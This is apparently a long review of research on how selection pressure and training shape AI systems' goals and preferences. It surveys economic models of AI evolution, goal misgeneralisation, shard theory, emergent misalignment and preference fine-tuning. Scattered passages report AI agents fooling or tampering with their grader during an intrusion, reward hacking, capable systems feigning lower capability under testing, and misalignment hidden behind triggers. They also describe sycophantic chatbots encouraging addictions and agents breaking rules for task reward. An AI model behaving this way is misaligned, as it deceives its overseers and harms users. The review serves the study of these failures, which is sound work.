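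Hendrycks (2023) makes the case mostly in words in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, and AI systems could meet all three because companies use different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy the designs that do well.

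Hendrycks expects selection to produce selfish AI, meaning systems whose behavior spreads their own design at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. In his example, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies only tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will generally earn more, and rivals will copy it.

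In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of this argument. He wanted it to reflect that people keep and recommend AI systems that please them, so AI should evolve to please people, at least for a while. He also wanted it to include contracts that reward AI agents for good results, like those people give human employees. A later post there, *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, argues that consumers' choices push AI models towards usefulness and sycophancy, and calls the selection pressures "relatively benign". Its main exception is military buyers, who want models that follow orders, including bad ones. The experiments on chatbots trained for approval suggest that sycophancy is more worrying than this, since some of the chatbots learned to encourage addictions.

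### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a working draft by Ely and Szentes (2024), models AI in a market economy. In this model, machines only help people produce things, whereas Hendrycks was concerned that AI would outcompete people.

Machines use electricity to produce output, which can become new machines or consumption goods. A single number, h, describes the AI in each machine. The AI turns the first h units of output into new machines and the rest into consumption goods, and it copies its code onto every machine it makes. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it, but they can't rewrite its software.

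Suppose, as an invented example, that H machines share one unit of electricity and produce 4H/(H + 1) units of output, and that each machine lasts one period. A single machine produces 2 units. If h is 1, it replaces itself and leaves 1 unit for people, which is the most they can get. Three machines would produce 3 units but need all of it to replace themselves.

Suppose a copying error produces some machines with h = 1.1. If they get as much electricity as the others, their number grows by 10% each generation and is almost 11 times as large after 25 generations. They spread only because they divide their output slightly differently, not because they want to spread.

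Whether the market stops faulty machines from spreading depends on what buyers can observe. If buyers can read h, prices can depend on it, and machines with h above 1 might sell for nothing. In the example, running a faulty machine at full power would then cost 1 in electricity and yield consumption goods worth 0.9, plus some worthless machines, so its owner would switch it off. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these keep the efficient economy stable. But even when buyers can read h, the efficient economy can have one price for all machines, and the faulty ones then spread.

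In the efficient economy, if buyers can't tell machines apart, faulty ones always get enough electricity to spread. The only stable outcome in the example is then three machines, each of which gets a third of the electricity and makes one new machine. People get nothing to consume. No variant can grow faster, because a third of the electricity isn't enough to make more than one copy.

In the case that Ely and Szentes consider most realistic, buyers see a noisy signal of how many machines a machine's maker produced. Their main theorem is that even very slight noise makes zero consumption the only stable outcome. Small faults are hard to detect and still give an advantage. Suppose the error in the signal is at most 0.1 either way, and becomes steadily less likely as it approaches that limit. A machine with h = 1.01 then produces a suspiciously high signal only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers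 destroyed all its offspring whenever that happened, its line would still grow by about 0.5% per generation.

The proof depends on large errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same machine would produce a suspicious signal 5% of the time, and destroying its offspring in those cases would shrink its line by about 4% per generation. The model also has buyers judge each machine by one noisy observation, whereas a real company could track a design for years and average out the noise. These assumptions make the theorem a weak basis for forecasting catastrophe, though it is still a good reason not to rely on prices alone.

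The model includes part of what Cowen asked for, since owners decide how to run machines based on what they earn. Contracts would make no difference to the AI, because h is a fixed program that doesn't respond to rewards.

### Eighty per cent task, twenty per cent conduct

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how selection settles conflicts between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. They build on the literature on preference evolution that Güth and Yaari started. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and they disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to derive several of the mathematical results and prepare drafts, which they then reviewed and edited.

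In one example, someone asks an assistant to share a document. It can send the document, which completes the task (the "task action"), or withhold it, which follows the rule (the "conduct action"). All copies of the assistant form a "lineage", and a share f of them takes the task action. In each generation, humans reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the rest leave none.

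Suppose humans reward the task in 80% of generations. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But a lineage in which every copy does so will die out the first time humans reward conduct, which takes five generations on average. If p is how often humans reward the task, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so the best choice is f = p. The most successful lineage therefore sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to conduct, a pattern called probability matching. A copy in that lineage succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

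The next table compares three lineages over ten generations, eight of which reward the task, when m is 2:

| Share choosing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Final size, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A gambler who reinvests all her winnings faces the same problem. She does best in the long run by dividing her money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so that no single loss ruins her.

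Brennan and colleagues call the growth that a lineage gives up by choosing some other f its "regret". It equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For the 90/10 split, this is 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044 nats per generation (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). After 100 generations, a lineage with this split is typically about 1% as large as the matching one. With several kinds of situation, the total regret is the average across them, weighted by how often each occurs. If humans never reward the task in some situation, p and the best f are both 0, so the rule is absolute there.

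### Three ways to settle the conflict

A designer usually won't know p in advance, so Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of policy. A *task-only* policy always completes the task. Selection favours it in a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished. Its lineage dies out, however, among humans who sometimes reward conduct.

A *fixed linear* policy weighs the stakes on each side:

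f = σ(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)

Here u_T and u_C are the task and conduct stakes, θ_T and θ_C are their weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. The policy's weakness is that a valuable enough task outweighs any rule. In the main simulation of 144 situations, humans never reward the task when the conduct stakes are 2 or more. Yet with the best-fitting weights (θ_T = 2.18, θ_C = 2.98) and conduct stakes of 2.5, the agent breaks the rule 29% of the time when the task stakes are 3 and more than 99% of the time when they are 6. Setting θ_T to zero would remove the effect of urgency, but the agent would then complete the task at most half the time, even where humans almost always want it to.

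A *learned* policy counts what humans have rewarded in each situation:

f = (α + k)/(α + β + n)

The agent breaks the rule with probability (k + α)/(n + α + β), where n is the number of times the situation has come up, k is the number of those times humans rewarded the task, and α and β set the agent's initial leaning. If α and β are both 1, the agent starts with a probability of one half. After 139 encounters in which humans never rewarded the task, the probability falls to 1 in 141. The formula doesn't include the stakes, so urgency makes no difference.

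Brennan and colleagues call this process "socialization" when humans supply the rewards. After 20,000 simulated generations, the learned policy's regret was 0.005 nats per generation, compared with 0.074 for the best linear policy. But it needed about 1,260 generations to overtake the linear policy, and in 20 of the 60 situations where humans never reward the task, it still broke the rule more often than the linear policy did. The simulated humans also switch abruptly from weighing the two sides to never rewarding the task, a pattern that a linear formula can't follow. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can learn more flexible trade-offs, so their criticism of fixed weights doesn't apply directly to it.

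The same result can occur without learning. Suppose many lineages each keep their own fixed f. Selection makes the successful lineages more common, so the mix of lineages changes, as the mix of people does in Ao and Wu's model. The population's average f follows the counting formula exactly if the starting values have a suitable distribution.

The learned policy less clearly involves a change of preference. Its f is also the agent's best estimate of how often humans reward the task, so one could say that the agent always follows the rule "match what humans reward" and only its beliefs change. Bowles would not count that as a change of preference. This objection doesn't apply to selection among lineages with a fixed f, because those lineages have no beliefs to update.

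### How task-only training erodes what an agent learned

Suppose an agent learns from humans never to share a certain document, and its developer then trains it in a sandbox that rewards sharing it. The following table gives the results when both α and β are 1 and an evaluator checks one copy each time:

| Agent's memory | Earlier rewards for conduct | Sandbox rewards until at least half the copies break the rule | Sandbox rewards until a first violation is likely |
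|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Moves 10% towards the latest reward | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Moves 10% towards the latest reward | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

Reversing the disposition of an agent that keeps everything takes as many sandbox rewards as the human rewards that formed it. But the first violation comes much sooner, after roughly √(2n log 2) sandbox rewards, where n is the number of earlier rewards for conduct. Running many copies makes it come sooner still. If an evaluator checks 100 copies each time, the number of sandbox rewards before the first violation falls from 37 to 4.

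An agent that gives more weight to recent rewards loses its socialization within a few steps in the sandbox, however long it spent among humans. But it adapts faster when human judgements change, and it recovers faster if the sandbox came first. If an agent weights all rewards equally, it needs about as many human rewards to unlearn the sandbox behavior as it had sandbox rewards.

### Learning a rule or building it in

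Developers could instead build in a prohibition that keeps f at 0 whatever happens. Brennan and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of a strong prior, with β infinite. A large β acts like many imaginary observations of humans rewarding conduct.

The table below shows the calculated chance that a deployment of 100 copies survives 139 encounters with a situation. In the middle column, humans never reward the task, and one violation by any copy ends the deployment. In the last column, humans reward the task 5% of the time, and the deployment ends only if no copy takes the rewarded action.

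| Starting point | Humans never reward the task | Humans reward it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (β = 1) | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| Strong prior (β = 10,000) | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 100% | 0.1% |

A prohibition is therefore the safest choice if the designer is right, but almost always fatal if not. Brennan and colleagues recommend that designers build in the rules they are sure of and let agents learn the rest.

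The case against mistaken prohibitions relies on a harsh penalty for caution, since a copy that refuses a rewarded task leaves no successors. If refusing only halved a copy's successors, always refusing would be best for the lineage whenever humans rewarded the task at most half the time. An assistant that wrongly refuses one request in twenty may annoy people, but its developer is unlikely to withdraw every copy. The model also doesn't let agents ask for clarification, which would often be better than performing or refusing the task.

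### Small neural networks

A counting formula poorly describes how real AI systems learn, so Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Each network took the two stakes as inputs and output the probability of choosing the task. Some networks learned to predict which action humans would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes an agent's own rewarded actions more likely. The researchers trained each kind on either its whole history or only the newest observation.

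The networks went through 20,000 generations with human rewards and then 3,000 in a sandbox. These are averages over five runs:

| Training | Regret after the human phase (nats) | Rule-breaking after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, whole history | 0.0011 | 12% |
| Prediction, newest only | 0.13 | Over 99% |
| REINFORCE, whole history | 1.1 | 0.01% or less |
| REINFORCE, newest only | 1.3 | About 100% |

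The counting formula gives a regret of about 0.005 and a rule-breaking rate of 13%, so only the prediction network with its whole history behaved as the theory predicts. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always choosing the action humans rewarded more often, because that is best for a single copy. Probability matching is therefore a prediction about agents that people copy or discard as a group, and ordinary reinforcement learning may not produce it.

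REINFORCE with the whole history also resisted the sandbox best. Its high regret comes from situations where humans are divided and it always picks the same side. Where humans never reward the task, it followed the rule almost perfectly, at least for the stakes it had seen in training. At twice the highest task stakes from training, the two REINFORCE networks chose the task 69% and 83% of the time, compared with 8% and 9% for the prediction networks. With an explicit marker for the situations where humans never reward the task, a prediction network did worse and chose the task 43% of the time.

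### When matching stops being best

Probability matching is best only if every copy faces the same verdict and copies that take the wrong action leave no successors. Both assumptions are strong, and Brennan and colleagues relax each in an appendix, keeping p at 80%.

If all copies get the same verdict in only half the generations, and each copy gets its own verdict in the rest, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 88%. It rises to 97% if one generation in ten has a common verdict, and to 100% if none does. A platform that bans a behaviour gives all copies the same verdict, but when millions of users judge their own assistants, each copy comes closer to getting its own. Selection by those users would favour an assistant that nearly always completes the task.

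The second assumption matters just as much. If a copy that breaks the rule keeps 10% of its usual successors, the best share for the task is 89%. If it keeps 20% or more, the best policy is to ignore the rule completely, even though humans reward conduct in a fifth of generations and the penalty can remove up to 80% of an offender's successors.

Even when matching is best, a lineage matches whatever its environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues emphasise that a badly designed or manipulated environment can teach an agent undesirable behaviour as effectively as a good one can teach it good behaviour. If users' ratings determine which copies survive and flattery earns higher ratings, the lineage will learn to flatter.

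The paper's model also assumes that agents can't influence the verdict. The paper opens with an incident from the summer of 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents from a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The model can explain why agents might put a task before a rule, but it leaves out attempts to influence the grading.

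### Selection on people instead

Ao and Wu, in another unreviewed preprint from November 2026, apply selection to the people who use their "moral AI". The AI "need not possess preferences", and it becomes more or less common only as people adopt it or give it up.

Like Hendrycks, Ao and Wu find that a constrained AI can lose out in the long run, but for almost the opposite reason. Hendrycks thinks constraints are a handicap, whereas in Ao and Wu's model the visible constraint makes the AI worth using, and demand disappears only because the mix of people changes. Visibility also has a different role than in Ely and Szentes's model, where buyers use it to stop faulty machines from spreading.

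The model has three variations. If people only sometimes see which AI the other side uses, demand runs out earlier, and at least as many conditional cooperators remain. If the restriction occasionally fails, its users can sometimes defect, so the AI may stay in demand longer and erode cooperative preferences further. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained, there is an equilibrium in which everybody adopts the moral AI and selfish people have no advantage, but in other equilibria they still do.

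The models also differ in how closely they follow the indirect evolutionary approach. Of the three formal models, only Ao and Wu's, which is about people, contains preferences in the economist's full sense. Selection acts on those preferences, which then guide what people choose. In the other two, selection acts directly on rules of behaviour, which are h for the machines of Ely and Szentes and f for the lineages of Brennan and colleagues.

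## How training forms a model's goals, studied without the economics

Since at least 2019, alignment researchers have studied how training produces an AI's goals, under names such as inner alignment, goal misgeneralisation, shard theory and emergent misalignment. This work is the strongest evidence against the claim that alignment research rarely treated an AI's own goals as endogenous.

### What a system is trained for and what it pursues

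Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because although somebody looked for a shape that would keep water in, the cap itself does no searching.

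Training is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that score well on an objective the programmers chose, called the base objective. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, it has its own objective, called the mesa-objective, which nobody wrote. Suppose the base objective rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward in training, but different rewards in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The inner alignment problem is how to get the mesa-objective to match the base objective.

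In Hubinger and colleagues' framework, as in the indirect evolutionary approach, agents needn't want what selection rewards. They compare training with biological evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who may decide not to have children. They offer this only as an analogy and acknowledge that the conditions under which training produces optimisers are very poorly understood. Their framework therefore has no rule for deriving the model's objective from the one used in training.

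### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. They trained agents in simple video games and then changed one feature of each game.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CoinRun** | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin |
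| **Maze with cheese** | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| **Maze with shapes** | A yellow line gives the reward | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of the time) |
| **Keys and chests** | Opening chests gives the reward, and keys are scarce | Keys are plentiful | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

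They call this goal misgeneralisation. The term applies only if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and a goal explains its behaviour better than an arbitrary rule for acting would, so an agent that merely gets stuck doesn't qualify. The researchers also checked that the CoinRun agent was heading right and not looking for the tall wall beside the coin, which an economist would recognise as inferring preferences from choices.

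The score alone can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level still collected it in 59.13% of test levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it by accident in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. An agent that only runs right, and so reaches 55.5% of randomly placed coins, would miss the coin in about 0.9% of all training levels. A difference in reward of less than 1% was therefore enough to change the learned goal considerably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, agents kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large region.

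These experiments study how dispositions form by varying the agent's experience, keeping the reward rule the same, and then testing the agent somewhere new, as Bowles's definition of a preference requires. An economist would notice that they lack a law of motion, a rule like f that predicts which goal a given training environment will produce. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions: training must be varied enough to teach real skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler or pay off more often than the intended goal, but this doesn't explain why a little variety was enough in one game and not in the other. The experiments also have no equilibrium between the agent and its environment, and their only welfare criterion is the designer's intended reward.

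### Reward as a cause of values

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) rejects the common idea that a trained agent wants reward. Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. It hasn't strengthened any thoughts about the button, so a robot that later learns what the button does has no particular reason to press it. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot care less about rubbish. This is the goal-preservation argument applied to a goal that training formed.

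Turner and Quintin Pope developed a similar account of people, called shard theory, which CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises. For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time this creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, here around friends. The overview *Shard Theory* extends the programme to artificial agents and gives its aim as explaining how reinforcement schedules systematically relate to learned values, an explanation that an economist would call a law of motion for preferences.

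There already is an exact law of motion for a network's weights. REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's argument covers, changes the weights w after each action by the rule

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + α Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; wₜ)

Here π is the probability of taking action a in situation s, R is the reward, α sets the step size, and ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely. Suppose a single weight, w, sets the robot's chance of picking up rubbish at 1/(1 + e^−w), and w starts at 0. If α and R are both 1, the first rewarded pick-up raises w to 0.5 and the chance from 50% to 62%. A second raises w to 0.88 and the chance to 71%.

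In this rule, reward only multiplies the change in weights, so the network doesn't need to represent reward. AI researchers know the rule exactly, but they can't tell from a large model's billions of weights which goal, if any, it has. Economists, by contrast, know what they mean by a taste θ but have to assume the rule f that changes it.

A reader of the essay objected that training selects for reward, since deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of it. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as rubbish being put in the bin. Kokotajlo (2025) gives a stronger version of the objection in *AI Goals Forecast*. An agent that understands its training but pursues something other than its score will sometimes score lower than an agent that pursues the score directly, and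 training will then change it.

Turner limited the claim to one family of learning methods and had not analysed agents that start as language models. This gap is significant because a language model has already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

Kokotajlo describes the training of an imagined future system, Agent-3, in some detail, but says he is extremely uncertain which goals it would have. He lists six possibilities: the written specification, the developers' intentions, a distorted version of either, reward itself, proxies for reward, and other goals, such as values absorbed from internet text. An economist would recognise the role of institutions here. A company may tell its model always to be honest while its raters reward finished tasks, for example, so that the model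 learns a looser idea of honesty. Kokotajlo's list shows how far researchers are from a law of motion for goals, a rule for how training changes them.

### Narrow training, broad change

Experiments on language models have found that training on one narrow task can change behaviour much more widely. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the best-known case, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code, and the models then behaved in toxic ways on general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a fine-tuned model that suggested hiring an assassin to solve a user's marital troubles, which the original model did not do.

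Two control groups help to explain this "emergent misalignment". Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code written for an educational purpose. The second result suggests that flaws in the code weren't enough, and that the model's wider behaviour depended on the apparent reason for writing them. An economist might compare this with Breer and Locke's experiment, where assigned tasks changed people's attitudes to unrelated subjects.

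It's less clear whether fine-tuning gave the models a new disposition or removed an old one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours the second reading in its subtitle, where narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". A full account would need to describe how earlier and later training interact, as the counting formula does for agents that learn a rule from humans and lose it in a sandbox.

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, may have similar effects. The change would then come from feedback that rewards the wrong thing. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning could lead to broader misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) and released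 their code, data and models.

Later work has also studied remedies, such as "inoculation prompting", which instructs a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. As with the educational code, the idea is that doing something on request has less effect on a model's general disposition. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model might then pass a general test but misbehave when a particular cue appears, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did with susceptible users.

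Developers also try to train a model's character directly. In constitutional AI, as Hadfield and Koh explain, they write a set of principles and train the model to choose outputs that it predicts will better fit those principles. The principles are an institution in Bowles's sense, but writing them doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt them as intended. Kokotajlo reads an experiment on one of Anthropic's Claude models as a case where the model adopted a different version of the company's principles from the one intended.

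This is a sustained line of research on how an AI's environment forms its dispositions. Langosco and colleagues took up the problem Hubinger and colleagues had described, other researchers replicated their CoinRun result, and the experiments on emergent misalignment build on one another. The second part of the claim is therefore wrong if it means that alignment researchers rarely studied how an AI's goals form. It may still be right that they rarely used the economics of endogenous preferences to do so.

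### Measuring a model's preferences and changing them

Research that measures a model's preferences draws on economics more directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives language models many choices and checks whether a single consistent utility function fits their answers. It found that more capable models appeared to have more coherent values. It also proposes changing those values, which it calls "utility control".

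A model's coherence explains little about where its values came from. Like Omohundro's traveller, a model could become consistent in several ways. More capable models also tend to differ from weaker ones in their data and training, so comparing them doesn't show which parts of training made their choices more consistent.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured attitudes to risk in twelve models. Each model chose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. They estimated how strongly it disliked risk from the utility function

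V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B).

Suppose a safe portfolio has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one has 12% with 30%. A model with a β below about 0.0066 will choose the risky portfolio more often than the safe one. Based on their estimated βs, Qwen would choose the risky portfolio about 73% of the time and Ministral about 40%. An investor's choice of model could therefore affect the advice even if the instructions were the same.

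Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B), which had a β of about 0.009, towards two lower values, 0.0001 and 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly a model with the target β should favour one over the other, and trained Llama to reduce the squared difference between its scores and that figure. On new pairs, the first version had an estimated β of 0.000087 and the second had 0.00456. The original Llama would favour the safe portfolio in the example above, and both new versions would favour the risky one.

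In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the best choices for two kinds of player in economic games. *Homo economicus* maximises its own payoff, while *homo moralis* also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player scores 3 by cooperating with a cooperator, 5 by exploiting one, and 1 when both defect. If the player gives weight k to the result of everyone acting alike and the remaining weight to the result against a cooperator, cooperation is worth 3 and defection is worth 5(1 − k) + k. The player cooperates when k is above one half.

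The training carried over to other settings. Lu and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers, using prompts that encouraged either collusion or competition. When the prompts encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged nearly monopoly prices, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. When the prompts encouraged competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less. In questions about self-driving cars, both versions favoured saving more lives, but the self-interested one became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk.

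By Bowles's test, the researchers had changed the model's preferences, because the effect appeared in situations outside the training. But they chose the target preferences themselves. Both fine-tuning studies show that training can install a preference. Neither explains how models acquire their default preferences or includes an equilibrium in which the market determines which preferences developers install. Both measure success by whether a model matches the chosen utility function.

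The same measurements could help explain where a model's preferences come from. Researchers could estimate β after the model learned to predict text, after it learned to follow instructions and after RLHF, to find when its risk aversion appeared. They could then vary the data or feedback at that stage and check whether β changed.

### Whether there are stable preferences to explain

A more basic objection is that language models may have no stable preferences to explain. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) that challenges the idea that models have stable and steerable preferences. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Cook and colleagues (2026), which found that models showed sensible economic behaviour in simple settings, but that their preferences depended on framing and became less stable in complex tasks that unfolded over time.

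Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models reliably preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and that eleven scored above 0.95 out of 1 for ranking three portfolios consistently. But when two portfolios were identical, nine models scored below 0.1 for treating the labels A and B equally. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two.

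Choosing by label does no harm when the portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster point out, but it can matter when they are merely similar. Suppose a model's score for A is 3 points higher than for B and, after the portfolios swap labels, still 1 point higher. The label adds 2 points and the better portfolio adds only 1, so the model picks whichever portfolio comes first. The researchers corrected for this by averaging over both orders, but an ordinary user sees only one order.

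This kind of instability differs from preference change. The forum post *two notions of a goal* notes that an agent with a training cut-off stops learning goals after deployment, unlike people, who keep learning while they act. Such a model's answers may change with the order of the options even though its weights stay the same. An economist would say its choices depend on the frame, as people's often do.

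Shard theory also suggests that a model's values depend on context, so a single utility function may be the wrong summary of what training produces. Even in the small CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxies. A theory of how context-dependent values form would have to predict which values appear in which context. If researchers identify the contexts only after seeing the behaviour, the theory can fit almost any result.

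### Economists ask where an AI's preferences come from

In their survey for a handbook on the economics of AI, Hadfield and Koh list agents with changing preferences among the open questions for economists. They also ask how competition will shape the agents that companies build. In a footnote, they cite Bernheim's theory of chosen preferences, which Carroll and colleagues had already used to simulate people.

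One possibility they discuss is a "preference selection game", in which people choose the preferences of AI agents that will bargain for them. Suppose two agents have to divide 10 points, and each owner can build a tough agent that refuses less than 7 or a soft one that accepts 3. Two soft agents split the points equally, and a tough one gets 7 from a soft one. Each owner therefore wants a tough agent if the other has a soft one, but if both build tough ones, there is no deal. The agents' preferences are endogenous because strategic competition explains why their owners chose them. The game assumes that owners can give their agents whatever preferences they choose, but the experiments on goal misgeneralisation give reason to doubt this.

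In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) drop that assumption. They say that pretraining and later training produce AI preferences in ways we don't understand well, and cite goal misgeneralisation as one reason a designer might not know an AI's preferences. Their model takes those preferences as given but hidden. In their main examples, the best action for a human is x, while the AI prefers x + b, where b is its bias. If x is 20 and b is 2, the AI prefers 22, which would lose the human 2² = 4 points. Different training procedures lead the designer to different beliefs about b, but the model doesn't explain how a procedure produces the bias.

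That missing explanation affects their results. In one example, the designer tests an AI before deciding which actions to allow, and a capable AI can pretend to be less capable. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can do as well as if she knew the AI's capability and bias. If they are more biased, testing is useless, so she can do no better than offer every system the same set of actions. Which case applies depends on how training affects capability and bias together.

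## Why the idea was applied to users more than to the AI

Economists who design rules for AI systems often take the systems' preferences as given, and most researchers who study how training forms those preferences don't use economics. To help explain this, the table below compares thirteen of the works discussed so far. Its last column gives the source of each work's account of how preferences or goals change.

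| Work | What can change | What stays fixed | Source of the account of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Users' interests and the mix of users | The system's objective | A rule the researchers wrote for their simulation |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Users' chances of clicking | The reward for a click | Research on polarisation, simplified |
| Carroll and colleagues (2022) | Users' tastes | The recommender's objective | An economic model of chosen preferences |
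| Franklin and colleagues | People's preferences | The AI's values, which they leave out | Behavioural science |
| Carroll and colleagues (2024) | A person's reward function | The objective the AI maximises | Reinforcement learning, with the rule left open |
| Kanwal and Tran | Four layers of a person's preferences | The AI's aim of improving well-being | Psychology and behavioural economics, with the rule left open |
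| Ao and Wu | The mix of people | Each person's preferences | The indirect evolutionary approach |
| Williams and colleagues | A chatbot's behaviour | The simulated users' instructions | The training algorithm |
| Everitt and colleagues | An agent's utility function | How the agent scores the future | Decision theory |
| Miller and colleagues | An AGI's utility function | The AGI's first goal | Game theory |
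| Langosco and colleagues | The goal an agent learns | The reward rule | Experiments, with no general rule |
| Ely and Szentes | The mix of machines | Each machine's program | Selection in a market |
| Brennan and colleagues | How often copies put the task before a rule | How often humans reward each action | Evolutionary economics and statistical learning |

The first seven works let people's preferences vary, and three of them drew on economics for at least part of their account of how those preferences change. The other six let the AI's goals vary, and three of those used economics or game theory. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it probably over-represents economic models of AI agents, so these counts can't measure the field. Still, they give no sign that the work on people's preferences borrowed more from economics.

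The works aren't independent of each other either. Micah Carroll led two of them and helped write a third. The acknowledgements in his 2022 paper list David Krueger, and those in the 2024 paper list Tom Everitt, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nora Ammann. Everitt worked on both problems, first studying agents that rewrite their own utility functions and later co-writing the paper on path-specific objectives. So at least some of the people who studied changing users knew the work on changing agents well.

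### What the papers cite

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues has the longest list of economic works on preference change, which it reviews in an appendix. The list runs from John Harsanyi's 1953 paper through Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, Robert Pollak, and Stigler and Becker to recent models, but it doesn't include Bowles, or Güth and Yaari. Most of the economics listed is about how to judge or plan a life in which preferences change, and much less is about how institutions or selection produce those preferences.

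The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites only one economic model of how preferences change, by Bernheim and colleagues. They used it to simulate users for testing their method, not to develop the method itself. They took the problem from AI research. For the claim that recommenders trained on long-term engagement have an incentive to manipulate users, they cite three earlier papers on AI systems, including those by Krueger and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans.

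Franklin and colleagues cite none of the economists who modelled endogenous preferences. Both they and the 2022 paper cite "How actions create – not just reveal – preferences", an article in a cognitive science journal. Kanwal and Tran draw on psychology and social theory as well as economics. They cite experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preference was weak.

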